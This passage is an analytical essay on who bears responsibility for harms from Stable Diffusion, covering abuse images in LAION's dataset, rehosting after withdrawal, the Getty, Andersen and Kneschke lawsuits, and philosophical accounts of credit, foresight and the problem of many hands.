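| The researchers who trained the 1.x versions | Screen the pictures and leave out explicit ones | Put a warning on the model card and recommended an output filter |
| Stability AI | Make screening a condition of its support | Says it filtered the data for its later models |
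| Runway | Hold back version 1.5, or withdraw it when reports of misuse appeared | Withdrew it in August 2024 |
| Hugging Face | Stop hosting the model | Left version 1.5 up until Runway removed it, and later hosted copies |
| Civitai | Stop hosting the model and its derivatives | Was still offering them after Runway's withdrawal |

It would have been easiest to keep the known images out before LAION published the dataset, when a hash check would have protected every later user. The trainers had another chance, and Thiel faults them for using a broad cross-section of LAION-5B that included material LAION's own software had rated unsafe. Stability could have insisted on screening because it was paying, and perhaps Hugging Face could have too. Thorn lists both as funders of the dataset, though it is unclear how much say either had over its contents.

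Cleaner training data would not have stopped all the misuse. Offenders mostly use versions of the model that hobbyists and informal groups have altered, and Thorn thinks better practice by the original developers would have had limited effect unless those people followed it too. Screening would still have kept known pictures of abused children from being used to train the model, whatever others later did with the weights.

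A university team measured the problem after an outsider's tip, and could do so only because LAION had published its data. Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same flaw to varying degrees, but their makers don't let anyone inspect their training data. The scandal may have made developers more secretive. Stability's model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, mentions only "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data", and *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) suggests that the scrutiny of LAION may be the reason.

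In the statements above, no organization offers compensation to the children. LAION was most directly involved in the error, but as a small non-profit it could hardly have paid much. The companies had investors' money, but each could say that someone else had chosen the links or published the weights. Thorn notes that ignoring voluntary guidelines like its own carries no legal liability.

### Copies after the withdrawal

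Thiel wanted models withdrawn as well as the datasets. He told Fortune (2023), referring to Stable Diffusion 1.5, that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download". In August 2024 he praised LAION's clean-up but called for the withdrawal of "tainted models".

Runway's withdrawal achieved much less than that. Thorn found no sign that GitHub or Civitai had done the same. On Hugging Face, a community account had a copy of version 1.5 online by 7 September 2024, nine days after Runway removed the original. The copy's listing showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November 2025. Because the number fell, it must cover a recent period rather than the model's lifetime. The withdrawal may have reduced use somewhat, but people were also moving to newer models, and other copies existed, at least one of which was still on Hugging Face in August 2026.

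Many people use these copies for ordinary research. *SCALE* (2026), an October paper on improving image generation, builds on version 1.5. In a required statement on safeguards for models at high risk of misuse, *SCALE* cites the filter that comes with the standard software and runs by default. That filter checks the model's output, so it does nothing about the training data.

Hugging Face acted more firmly on the dataset. Thorn found what appeared to be a leftover copy of LAION-5B there and reported it, and Hugging Face disabled access through its moderation process.

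### From Civitai to Hugging Face

In May 2025, the model host Civitai banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. Most of these models imitate famous women, and people have used them to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. The Oxford Internet Institute said the ban would cover all 35,000 such models in its study, and researchers at the University of Zurich later counted at least 50,000 deletions.

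Civitai had announced the ban in advance, and users organised to save the files. By July they had put more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They gave the models generic names, so visitors and moderators could not tell from the page what a model was for. 404 Media's reporter identified them with help from the Zurich researchers' list, which included a hash of every deleted file. A host could also use such a list to identify models, much as PhotoDNA identifies pictures, though an exact hash would miss an altered file.

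The Zurich researchers Wagner and Cetinic conclude in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) that nobody can fully recall models once they are in open circulation. They are right, but the ban seems to have done some good, since only about one in ten of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face by then, and those were harder to find. However, the effort was still under way, and nobody knows how many copies people kept privately.

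Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media. A week later it told Transformer, for the article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines", and asked people to report what they found. Transformer sent it a list of addresses. Hugging Face removed some of the models, left others up, and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded most of them.

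Part of the difficulty is that sources disagree about what Hugging Face's rules cover. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), which compared the site with Civitai before Civitai's ban, says Hugging Face explicitly prohibits models of identifiable people made without their consent. 404 Media read the policy and found no such rule. The clause it quotes bans sexual content "created without explicit consent", which supports 404 Media's narrower reading, since a model file is not itself sexual content. *Deepfakes on Demand* also found that enforcement appeared to depend on complaints, with almost 200 such models on Hugging Face in December 2024.

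### The hosts in 2026

Hugging Face's policy still bans sexual content that is made without consent or involves minors. In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics tested how well the company enforced this on Spaces, the part of the site where visitors use a model in their browser. Seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools produced a fake nude from a photograph of a clothed woman. In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed signs of checking their output and none checked requests. AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces, without advertising them as sexual. Of the requests they received, 73% were sexual, and nearly 7% of those involved a minor.

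These figures come from a letter that Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, sent to Hugging Face on 30 July (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). According to the letter, the company had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards some developers use and said it was working on the problem, but had also said that it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole site. Hassan asked whether it had ever tried, and what duties the host, the tool's operator and the model's developer each had. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

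Hugging Face has a weaker excuse with Spaces than it had with Stable Diffusion 1.5. It can't control a file that someone has already downloaded, but visitors use a Space through its own website, and it can take the Space offline. Even if it can't filter every request, it could test the most popular image editors before promoting them. AI Forensics tested nine.

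## How have courts assigned responsibility among funders, researchers and dataset makers?

The most detailed court ruling on who is responsible for Stable Diffusion came from a lawsuit that Getty Images brought against Stability AI in London in January 2023. Getty alleged that the company had used millions of its stock photographs without permission. It also tried to bring in the child abuse images, arguing that any association with them would tarnish its trade marks. But a party to an English case can rely only on what is in its pleadings, or formal written statements, and Getty's mentioned pornography, violence and propaganda but not child abuse. The judge, Joanna Smith, excluded the subject at the start of the trial in June 2025 and refused to let Getty add it. The Court of Appeal agreed with her reading of the pleadings.

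Getty had also dropped much of the rest of its case by the end of the trial, as the High Court of Justice recorded in its judgment that November. It gave up its claim that the training infringed copyright because it had no evidence that any of the training took place in Britain. The computers that Stability lent to CompVis, the university group in Munich, were abroad. Stability was a British company with developers in the country, but this did not help Getty, according to University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026). Getty also dropped its complaint about generated pictures that copied its photographs, because Stability had blocked the requests that produced them.

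Two main claims remained. Getty claimed that Stability had infringed its trade marks, because Stable Diffusion's images sometimes included Getty's watermark. It also claimed that the model itself was an "infringing copy" of its photographs, which Stability had imported or distributed. Both claims depended on what Stability had done with the model, so the judge had to decide who released versions 1.1 to 1.4.

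### One's own act, assistance and joint liability

Copyright and trade mark statutes make a person directly liable for doing particular acts without permission, such as copying a work, importing an infringing copy or using someone else's registered mark in trade. English law can also hold a person jointly liable if they got someone else to do the act or helped to carry out a plan the two shared. Anyone jointly liable may have to pay all the damages, but the claimant must plead and prove the joint wrong.

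Giving a wrongdoer a little help is not enough to make someone jointly liable. In *Sea Shepherd UK v Fish & Fish* (2015), a British charity had raised £1,730 for a campaign in which a conservation ship attacked a fish farm's tuna cages. A majority of the UK Supreme Court held that this contribution was too small to make the charity jointly liable. Joint liability also depends on what the person knew. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), the same court held that two directors were not jointly liable for their company's trade mark infringement, because nobody had shown that they knew the facts that made its sales unlawful.

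Stability supplied the computing for the training and plainly shared a project with CompVis. But Getty expressly disclaimed any claim that Stability was jointly liable with Robin Rombach, CompVis or Runway, and a court order of 28 March 2025 recorded this. Getty therefore had to prove that Stability itself had committed the wrongs.

### Paying for the training

Getty argued that Stability would not have let Rombach and CompVis use its computers unless they were developing the model on Stability's behalf or for its benefit. Stability replied that its support was speculative. The judge said Getty's assertion alone proved nothing, and the messages from the time showed only that Stability had been involved. Getty also suggested that the training images had been kept in Stability's storage on Amazon's servers. The judge thought this might well be right, but that it would only be further assistance.

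The judge held that, without a joint claim, Stability was not liable for funding the work and making it possible. It would not have been liable even if it had directed, commissioned or procured the infringing acts of others.

The judge was deciding whose act the alleged infringement was, and a person who procures an infringement has not personally committed it, even though whoever commissions something often has the most control over it. By its closing speech, Getty was no longer seriously contesting this point. Procurement can make a funder jointly liable, but Getty had ruled out joint liability. The ruling therefore does not mean that funders always escape liability under English law.

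### Releasing version 1.x

Who released the model mattered more. Getty accepted that if CompVis had released versions 1.1 to 1.4 on its own pages, Getty would lose its copyright claim over those versions and its trade mark claim over any watermarks that people generated with copies downloaded from those pages.

Getty started from Stability's admission in its formal defence that it "launched" Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Witness testimony was little help. The only witness to address the issue, Getty's own head of machine learning, Andrea Gagliano, confirmed that the files were on CompVis's pages. Getty therefore relied mainly on what Mostaque and others had written that summer.

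In an email of 19 July, separate from those to an investment firm and to Amazon, Mostaque asked for more money and said the first version of "our stable diffusion image model" was nearly ready. A week later he told colleagues in a chat, "We will be releasing stable diffusion v1++ on compvis and stability githubs then." When Christoph Schuhmann of LAION asked why they couldn't release a more advanced version immediately, Mostaque said he didn't want many versions circulating before the launch. Getty argued that a company that raised money on the model and decided its launch date and branding must have controlled its release. Getty added that Stability's two launch announcements had linked to the files.

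Apolinário Passos, a Hugging Face engineer, warned that a shared name would blur the distinction between the research model and Stability's commercial service. Both sides could use his warning. Getty could argue that people already took the name for a Stability brand. The judge noted that Passos seemed to regard the model and its code as a CompVis product, though she could not tell how much he knew about the release plans. His worry was reasonable, since three years later she had to separate the model from the service to decide which pictures Stability was responsible for.

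The evidence on the other side was mostly about where the files were hosted and whose names were on them. CompVis ran the pages and described the weights there as "research artifacts". The licence named Rombach and Runway's Patrick Esser as copyright owners, but that doesn't settle the matter by itself, because the licence defined the licensor broadly enough to include anyone distributing the model. Stability's announcement credited the same two men with leading the work. The Verge reported in September 2022 that Mostaque had said a research institute was releasing the model. Stability didn't send people to "our GitHub" until version 2.0.

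The judge found no basis for saying that Stability had published version 1.x on CompVis's pages or had been the "moving force" behind its publication. She reasoned that collaborators naturally say "we" and "our", and that a link only shows people where to find a file. She rejected Getty's suggestion that the use of CompVis's pages was "happenstance". CompVis had done the research and wanted to release the results itself, while Stability paid for the work and publicised it. Stability was therefore not directly liable for any of the alleged wrongs arising from that release.

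Mostaque's message about the two GitHub pages was probably Getty's best evidence, because it was about the release itself and included Stability among the publishers. But the message described a plan that wasn't followed. Stability had no GitHub page for the model in August, and CompVis published it alone.

The people who arranged the release never testified. Richard Vencu, an engineer who had worked for LAION before joining Stability, took part in some of the chats and was due to give evidence, but Stability dropped him the day before. Among the reasons its lawyers later gave was that Getty might ask him about abuse images in LAION's dataset, and he might need his own legal advice first. Getty wanted the judge to infer that his evidence would have hurt Stability. She declined, because the documents already suggested otherwise. She also drew no conclusion from Mostaque's absence, since Getty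 had not tried to show that he was available. Her finding is convincing on the documents she had, but the decision depended on what Getty could prove, and testimony from Mostaque or Rombach might have revealed an agreement about who controlled the release.

The judge also did not decide that CompVis was liable instead. Neither CompVis nor Runway was a defendant, so she had no reason to rule on their conduct. Getty had originally included version 1.5, which Runway published, but had removed it from its pleadings by the time she ruled. She mentioned it only in passing, as an "unofficial" version.

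### The watermarks

Stability accepted that it had offered version 1.x of the model through an API (an interface that lets outside software send requests to the model) and version 1.4 to the public through its website DreamStudio. It therefore could not say that someone else had released the model on these services. Both ran on computers outside Britain, but people in Britain could use them. Stability also accepted that it had released the later versions in the case.

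Getty puts a grey watermark with its name or that of its iStock brand across the pictures it displays, and customers who buy a licence get a copy without it. Some watermarked pictures were in Stable Diffusion's training data. The two sides' technical experts agreed that the model could reproduce the watermark because it was trained on many different photographs that carried it. If the model had been trained repeatedly on only one watermarked photograph, it would have learned the whole picture and not just the watermark.

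Nothing indicated that the developers had filtered out watermarked pictures when they began training version 1.1. For version 1.2 they excluded any picture that software rated as more than 50% likely to have a watermark, but some still got through. Stability's expert, Thomas Brox, said it was surprising that people could build such complicated models but not a filter that was always right.

Stability argued that users were responsible for whatever the model generated, and that only someone trying to get a watermark would get one. Getty had agreed not to rely on requests that included its trade marks, and it put forward some ordinary ones as evidence. Someone who asked for "photo of two girls hugging" got an imitation of Getty's watermark. Another user asked for a Japanese temple garden and complained that half the pictures carried something like Getty's grey stamp. Brox accepted that the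 requests had none of the features he thought would make a watermark more likely.

According to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*, the judge held Stability responsible, rather than the person who typed the request, because Stability had ultimate control over the training datasets. Getty succeeded only on old versions of the model, 1.x and 2.x, as CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports, and only where the watermark could confuse customers.

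Control over the data is a good reason to hold Stability responsible for version 2, which its own staff trained on data they had selected. It is a weaker reason for version 1.x, which CompVis trained on pictures that LAION had found. For that version, it seems more relevant that Stability put the model on its own site and could check the inputs and outputs.

As a result, responsibility for the same weights depended on how people accessed them. Stability could be liable for a watermark that version 1.4 generated on DreamStudio, but was not liable if someone downloaded version 1.4 from CompVis and generated the same picture at home.

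| Version and how people got it | Who supplied it | What the court decided about Stability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4, downloaded from CompVis's pages | CompVis | Not directly liable |
| 1.x through Stability's API, and 1.4 on DreamStudio | Stability | Responsible; some watermarks infringed |
| 1.5 | Runway | Nothing, because Getty had removed it from the case |
| 2.x | Stability | Responsible; some watermarks infringed, but the weights were not an infringing copy |
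| XL | Stability | Responsible for the release, but no infringement found |

### Whether the weights are a copy

With its remaining copyright claim, Getty tried to get round the fact that the training happened abroad. British law forbids people to import an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. An imported article can count as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Getty argued that the model was such an article and that downloading it in Britain amounted to importing it. On this view, the judge would only have to ask whether the training would have been unlawful if it had taken place in Britain.

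By then the claim covered only the later versions, because Stability had not supplied the downloads of version 1.x. Getty also conceded that the model did not contain copies of its photographs, but argued that the statute did not require the model to contain them.

The judge agreed with Getty that an article need not be a physical object (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). Otherwise, anyone who imported infringing material by downloading it might escape the rule. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, which rules out any model that "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" and never did (quoted in Engadget, *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*). Mondaq's summary is misleading because it describes the model as ceasing to be an infringing copy once it no longer contained the photographs, when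 in her view it had never contained them.

That is the more natural reading of "infringing copy", but under it a company can train a model abroad, in a way that might be unlawful in Britain, and then supply it there without importing an infringing copy. The ruling may also not protect every model. The experts told the court that a network can use some of its weights to memorise individual pictures, usually ones that appear many times in the training data. Getty did not argue that this had made the model a copy of its photographs, but another claimant could. A week after the ruling, in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

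The ruling also suggests that disclaiming joint liability hurt Getty less than it might seem. To make Stability jointly liable for CompVis's release, Getty would have had to show that CompVis did something unlawful. If the weights are not an infringing copy, CompVis did not distribute one by publishing them. A joint claim might have been more useful for the watermarks, though Getty would have had to show that CompVis was responsible for pictures that strangers generated on their own computers.

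### The appeal

In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point but refused Stability permission on the trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. She also added wording to the order to make clear that Getty had withdrawn its main copyright claim at the very end of the case and that the court had not decided it. This was sensible, because many people have taken the case as a ruling on whether developers may train models on copyrighted pictures.

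Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025) observes that permission to appeal was to be expected, since the point was new and could affect other intangible articles, such as ordinary software. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty would present its case there "this week".

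The High Court's ruling stands unless the Court of Appeal overturns it. According to Popple and Acton (2026), the appeal is about whether the model is an infringing copy. A win for Getty would therefore not revive its claim about training, and would matter most for versions that Stability published itself. It should not make Stability the publisher of version 1.x, because the judge's finding about who released that version does not depend on whether the weights are a copy.

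### Andersen v. Stability AI

In the United States, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists have sued several of the companies together. Their proposed class action, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, began in a federal court in San Francisco in January 2023. The defendants include Stability; Midjourney, which makes a rival image generator; and DeviantArt, an art-sharing site that built an image generator on Stable Diffusion. In an amended complaint that November, the artists added Runway, which they blame for version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, a version Getty had left out of its case.

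The artists accuse the companies of direct infringement, and also accuse Stability and Runway of inducing others to infringe. The US Supreme Court set out the rule on inducement in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software. A company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use to infringe copyright is liable for its users' resulting infringements, even if the company copies nothing itself. Executives' statements about a product can therefore be important evidence of the company's intent.

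The artists cited Mostaque's boast that Stability had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick refused Stability's request to dismiss the inducement claim. He read the artists as alleging that Stable Diffusion was built largely from copyrighted work and infringed by the way it operated, not just that some people might misuse a general tool. He thought Mostaque's statement supported this allegation. He also allowed copyright claims against Runway to continue.

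Mostaque's boast can't be literally true. The first stage of training alone covered about 485 million pictures, so a two-gigabyte file has room for about four bytes per picture, enough for four letters of text. The model may well have memorised some pictures, but it can't recreate them all. Orrick did not have to decide this, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true.

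Mostaque's words were more useful to the artists than to Getty because the two courts had different questions to decide. In Getty's case, his calling the model "ours" did not prove who had put the files on CompVis's pages. But his statement that the file could recreate the pictures in it described what the product did, and the artists could use that to argue that Stability had meant it to infringe. The artists also allege that the model contains copies of their work in some form, whereas Getty had conceded that it did not contain copies.

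The California approach is riskier for a defendant such as Runway. A company that distributes a model may have to answer for what its users do with it, even if another organisation paid for the training and a third collected the data. Orrick did not say in his order how much of the blame, if any, each company should bear.

Others have also sued in California. Getty has a separate case against Stability there, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*. Evox Productions, which photographs cars, has sued Stability, Runway and DeviantArt together, alleging that they trained image generators on at least 100,000 of its pictures, as Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports. These claimants don't need to decide in advance which company made Stable Diffusion, because they can sue all of them and leave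 the companies to argue over it.

### Kneschke v LAION

LAION supplied the data for every version of Stable Diffusion in the Getty case but was not a defendant there. A German photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION in Hamburg after finding one of his pictures in its LAION-5B dataset.

LAION downloaded Kneschke's picture while building the dataset, so that software could check whether the picture matched its caption. It did not keep the picture, but downloading a file makes a copy of it. LAION's frequent statement that it publishes only links therefore did not answer Kneschke's claim. The court could consider LAION's own conduct and did not need to ask whether LAION had helped someone else to infringe.

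The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024. It found that LAION had copied the photograph and that the copy did not qualify for the exemption for brief technical copies. But German law lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining, the analysis of large amounts of material by computer. The court held that making a dataset can count as research because others can use it to gain knowledge. It considered LAION's purpose non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away, even though companies used it to make commercial products.

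An organisation loses this protection if a company has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. Kneschke pointed to LAION's links with commercial AI companies, but the court held that he had shown neither decisive influence nor preferential access. It was not enough that some LAION members had paid jobs at such companies. Stability's funding of LAION did not make Stability liable in London, but the same funding could have deprived LAION of its defence in Hamburg if it had come with that influence and access.

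Kneschke appealed and lost again in December 2025, at the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court. This time the judges also relied on a broader exception, which lets anyone, including companies, copy works for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right in machine-readable form. The agency that displayed Kneschke's picture forbade automated downloading in its terms of use, but in ordinary sentences, which the court held did not count as machine-readable in 2021, when LAION made its copy. The court allowed Kneschke to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

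The Hamburg rulings cover the copy that LAION made to check a caption, not the copies that CompVis and Stability made when they downloaded pictures from LAION's links for training. A company that downloads pictures to build a commercial product could not rely on the research exception. It would have to use the broader exception, which becomes harder as more websites put their objections in a form that software can read.

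## Does taking credit for a model make an organisation responsible for its harms?

The London judge decided that Stability's money and publicity did not make it the publisher of Stable Diffusion 1.x. She was applying copyright and trade mark law. Someone could accept her ruling and still think that a company that takes the praise for a model should take some of the blame when people misuse it. The idea is especially appealing when a company calls a model "ours" in emails to investors and later tells reporters that someone else released it. It amounts to a short argument:

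1. An organisation that publicly claims credit for a model is asserting that it helped to create it.
2. A contributor who could have foreseen a harm, and could have done something to reduce it, has duties concerning that harm.
3. Therefore, organisations that claim credit for a model should answer for the harm people do with it.

Taking credit for a model does not by itself show that an organisation is responsible for its harms, because an organisation can help to create a model without being able to foresee or reduce a particular harm. The argument works only if organisations that claim credit could usually do both, and often they could not.

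### What a claim of credit is evidence of

In the invented case of Heron, a fraudster used an altered version of the voice generator to copy a young woman's voice and trick her father into sending money. The foundation that paid for Heron's training had put the model on the cover of its annual report, truthfully claiming to have helped create it. Suppose a second foundation had made the same claim but given nothing. It would owe people an apology for lying, but it would be strange to make it repay the father. The contribution matters morally, and the claim is only rather poor evidence of it, since organisations have reason to exaggerate their part at a launch and play it down after a scandal.

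Helping to create a model is also different from helping to cause each harm that follows. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) starts with the usual test of whether the outcome would have happened without the person's act. Someone whose act was necessary for the outcome is one causal factor among many. He argues that to single out an important cause, we have to judge what we were entitled to expect of the person. An oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, but he may rightly count as one of its main causes if he neglected a duty. The fraud against the father required the university group's method, but it also required the telephone, so the fact that the method was necessary doesn't settle whether the researchers did anything wrong.

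On Thompson's account, Heron's startup can't excuse itself by pointing out that the fraudster could have used a rival voice generator. Publishers of open models will often be tempted by this excuse, because a similar model usually exists. But if it excused the startup, it would equally excuse the rival and every other developer in turn, leaving nobody responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient cause been present. The existence of rivals can still matter to a government deciding whether a ban would do any good.

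### Foresight and the power to act

Thompson also asks whether a contributor could have done otherwise, and accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Contributors need not have foreseen the exact event if they should have known that something of the kind was likely. By this standard, Heron's startup can't plead ignorance. Anyone who releases software that copies a voice from ten seconds of audio should expect fraud, and the startup plainly did, because it added a watermark and forbade impersonation in the licence. A startup that had never thought about fraud couldn't plead ignorance either, because its ignorance would be negligent.

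Officials who say they "had no choice" usually mean that they had no say in what their options were, so Thompson asks what they could realistically have done. Perhaps regulators had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted that more be spent on safety. Similarly, Heron's foundation couldn't control what strangers did with the weights, but it could have refused to pay until the startup agreed to test the model for misuse. If it never raised the subject, it should answer for that omission, which is much less than answering for everything people later did with Heron.

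How much the argument from credit proves also depends on whether "answer for" means liability or only accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people who think only about liability overlook much of what matters about responsibility. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's view that accountability needs a forum, such as an oversight committee or a journalist, to question and judge the organisation. The argument from credit is fairly convincing if it is only about accountability. A foundation that boasts about Heron should at least be willing to tell the father what it paid for and what conditions it set, but whether it should repay him depends on what it did.

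### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands in government. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or the group as a whole. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to examine what each person had caused and whether their excuses were valid.

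In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, explain that she found it at several levels. No single person in a software company makes every decision, separate teams write separate parts, one program relies on others, and a fault may lie in the hardware. As a result, the most visible cause of an accident is often far from the important decision. In the fraud against the father, the phone call is the most visible cause, but the startup had decided two years earlier to make a voice copier available to anyone.

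Nissenbaum also described "ownership without liability", in which software companies claimed property rights in their products while using licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products did. Disputes over open models follow a similar pattern, except that the publisher keeps the reputation earned from a product it gives away.

Machine learning involves even more contributors, because developers often start from a base model that many people built. *No One to Blame* (2026) includes supply chains that cross organisations among the conditions under which nobody can achieve accountability for AI. Braham and van Hees had already argued in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that such conclusions are too quick, and Cooper and colleagues call tracing harms through base models "an addressable technical challenge".

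The history of Stable Diffusion mostly supports the optimists. Outsiders found out who had supplied the data, trained the model and published each version, though it took years and a lawsuit. Thompson acknowledges a harder problem, which is that the harm may be greater than the sum of everyone's faults. The father could get a fair account of what each of Heron's makers did wrong and find that their small failings don't add up to his loss.

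### How supply chains divide the work

Thompson was mainly concerned with people inside large organisations. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that AI systems increasingly depend on several organisations, each of which controls only its own part. Each also has an "accountability horizon", a point in the chain beyond which it cannot see, which may be only a step or two away. A developer can't anticipate every use of its model, and a company that builds the model into an app rarely knows how the developer trained it, so often nobody knows enough about both the training and the use to judge the risk.

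Cobbe and colleagues conclude that responsibility should depend on what each party actually does for the others. Some parties only supply supporting services that make no real difference to the outcome. The rest are responsible for different parts of the system and to different degrees. Cobbe and colleagues deliberately offer no formula for working out each party's responsibility, and researchers still lack much of the evidence they would need to do so. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little about how the organisations in AI supply chains are connected.

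Cobbe and colleagues wrote mainly about AI services that providers run on their own computers and can change or withdraw at any time. They accuse providers of using contracts to keep this control while disclaiming responsibility for what happens. The publisher of an open-weight model has nearly all its control before release, so its duties should be greatest then, when it can still filter the data, test the model or keep the weights private. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) similarly suggests that policymakers consider how a system is released when deciding who must deal with its harms.

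In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects about how they see responsibility for harm. Software engineers like to divide a large system into modules, self-contained parts that one person can work on without knowing the details of the rest. This makes the work faster, but the interviewees tended to treat harm as a separate module too, one that somebody else was responsible for.

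One person compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, and said he didn't know how to stop a customer from turning the pipe into gun barrels. Another had built a translation demonstration from existing open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for those parts, assumed that the next engineer would know about bias, and thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients worked much closer to the users, but was relieved that programme managers dealt with those users. Almost everyone accepted that AI could do harm, but thought that others involved in building or using it should deal with the problem.

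Reputation had the opposite effect. The translation engineer was somewhat concerned that his company's logo would be on the result. Another interviewee's employer had cancelled a contract after the press reported that the customer was using the employer's software unethically. Some interviewees feared personal consequences from a harmful use, even if they thought they couldn't have prevented it. Widder and Nafus therefore provide some evidence that public association with a product gives people a reason to care about its effects. The sample is small, and the interviews show how engineers explain their duties, which may differ from how their employers behave.

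Reputational damage can also fall on the wrong organisation. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each party can plausibly blame another, while companies' reputations suffer from problems that began elsewhere in the chain.

### Five grounds for responsibility

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. In disputes over credit, people also argue from who benefits from the model and what an organisation tells the public about its part in it.

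Benefit matters because it seems unfair for a company to keep the profits from a model while strangers bear the losses. Benefit can justify making someone pay even when they are not at fault, as strict liability does, but it is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Public representation matters because people may rely on it. If a phone company adopts Heron because the university's name suggests that someone competent has checked it, the university has helped create that trust.

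Applied to the father's loss, the five grounds give quite different answers:

| Party | Causal contribution | Control | Foresight | Benefit | Public representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation (funder) | Paid for the training | Could attach conditions to its grant | Had reason to ask about fraud | Good publicity | Prominent, on the cover of its annual report |
| University group (academic author) | Invented the method | Could withhold the method, but not the weights | Understood what the method could do | Citations and jobs | Prominent, as Heron's inventor |
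| Volunteers (dataset assembler) | Supplied the recordings | Chose the data, but not the release | Knew that others would train speech models on it | Little | Modest |
| Startup (releaser) | Trained and published Heron | Decided whether to release it and with what safeguards | Clear from its watermark and licence | Customers and investors | Prominent, as Heron's owner |
| Stranger (fine-tuner) | Removed the watermark | Complete control over posting the altered version | Knew the watermark exposed artificial speech | Perhaps nothing | None |

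Causal contribution includes everyone, so it does little to tell the parties apart. Public representation applies to the foundation, the university group and the startup, but not to the stranger. Control and foresight point to the stranger and the startup. Credit and responsibility coincide for the startup, the only party that ranks high on all five grounds, which may be why it is natural to think they belong together. But the foundation has plenty of credit and little control, and the stranger has plenty of control and little credit.

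The stranger may not have contributed to the fraud by removing the watermark. A father on the phone can't hear a faint watermark, so removing it made a difference only if a phone company or bank was using software to detect it. Otherwise the startup's original version would have worked just as well for the fraudster. The stranger still behaved badly, because he made such frauds harder to catch.

The answers change again with a different harm. Suppose an audiobook narrator discovers that the volunteers used her recordings without asking. The volunteers bear the most responsibility, because they chose the recordings and could have asked for permission. The startup shares the responsibility because it decided to train on the recordings. The stranger only altered the finished model and had no part in the original decision to use her work. This is why Thompson recommends describing the outcome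 as precisely as possible before deciding who is responsible for it.

Once it is clear that a party helped cause the father's loss, control and foresight seem the best guides to whether it did wrong. Benefit is more useful for deciding who should pay. Public representation is usually just evidence of the other grounds, but it can create a separate responsibility when someone relies on a misleading claim. For example, if the startup advertised its watermark as impossible to remove, it should answer for that claim even if the stranger was the one who removed it.

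### Honorary credit, powerless authors and anonymity

Scientific journals have gone further than AI developers in connecting credit with responsibility. Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026) write in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* that "credit entails accountability and accountability entails credit". There are good reasons to doubt that this principle applies directly to AI models.

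Credit is sometimes honorary. A laboratory may name a senior professor as an author of a paper he did not work on, and a startup may credit a funder out of politeness. Kiermer and colleagues argue that someone who did not contribute cannot answer for the work and so should not get the credit. That is a reason to correct the author list, but it doesn't make the professor responsible for a fraud in the paper, though he may have to explain why he accepted the credit. People who did the work can also go unrecognised. *What senior academics can do to support reproducible and open research* reports that 40% of early-career researchers said others had received credit for their work. If blame followed credit, it would often miss the people who contributed.

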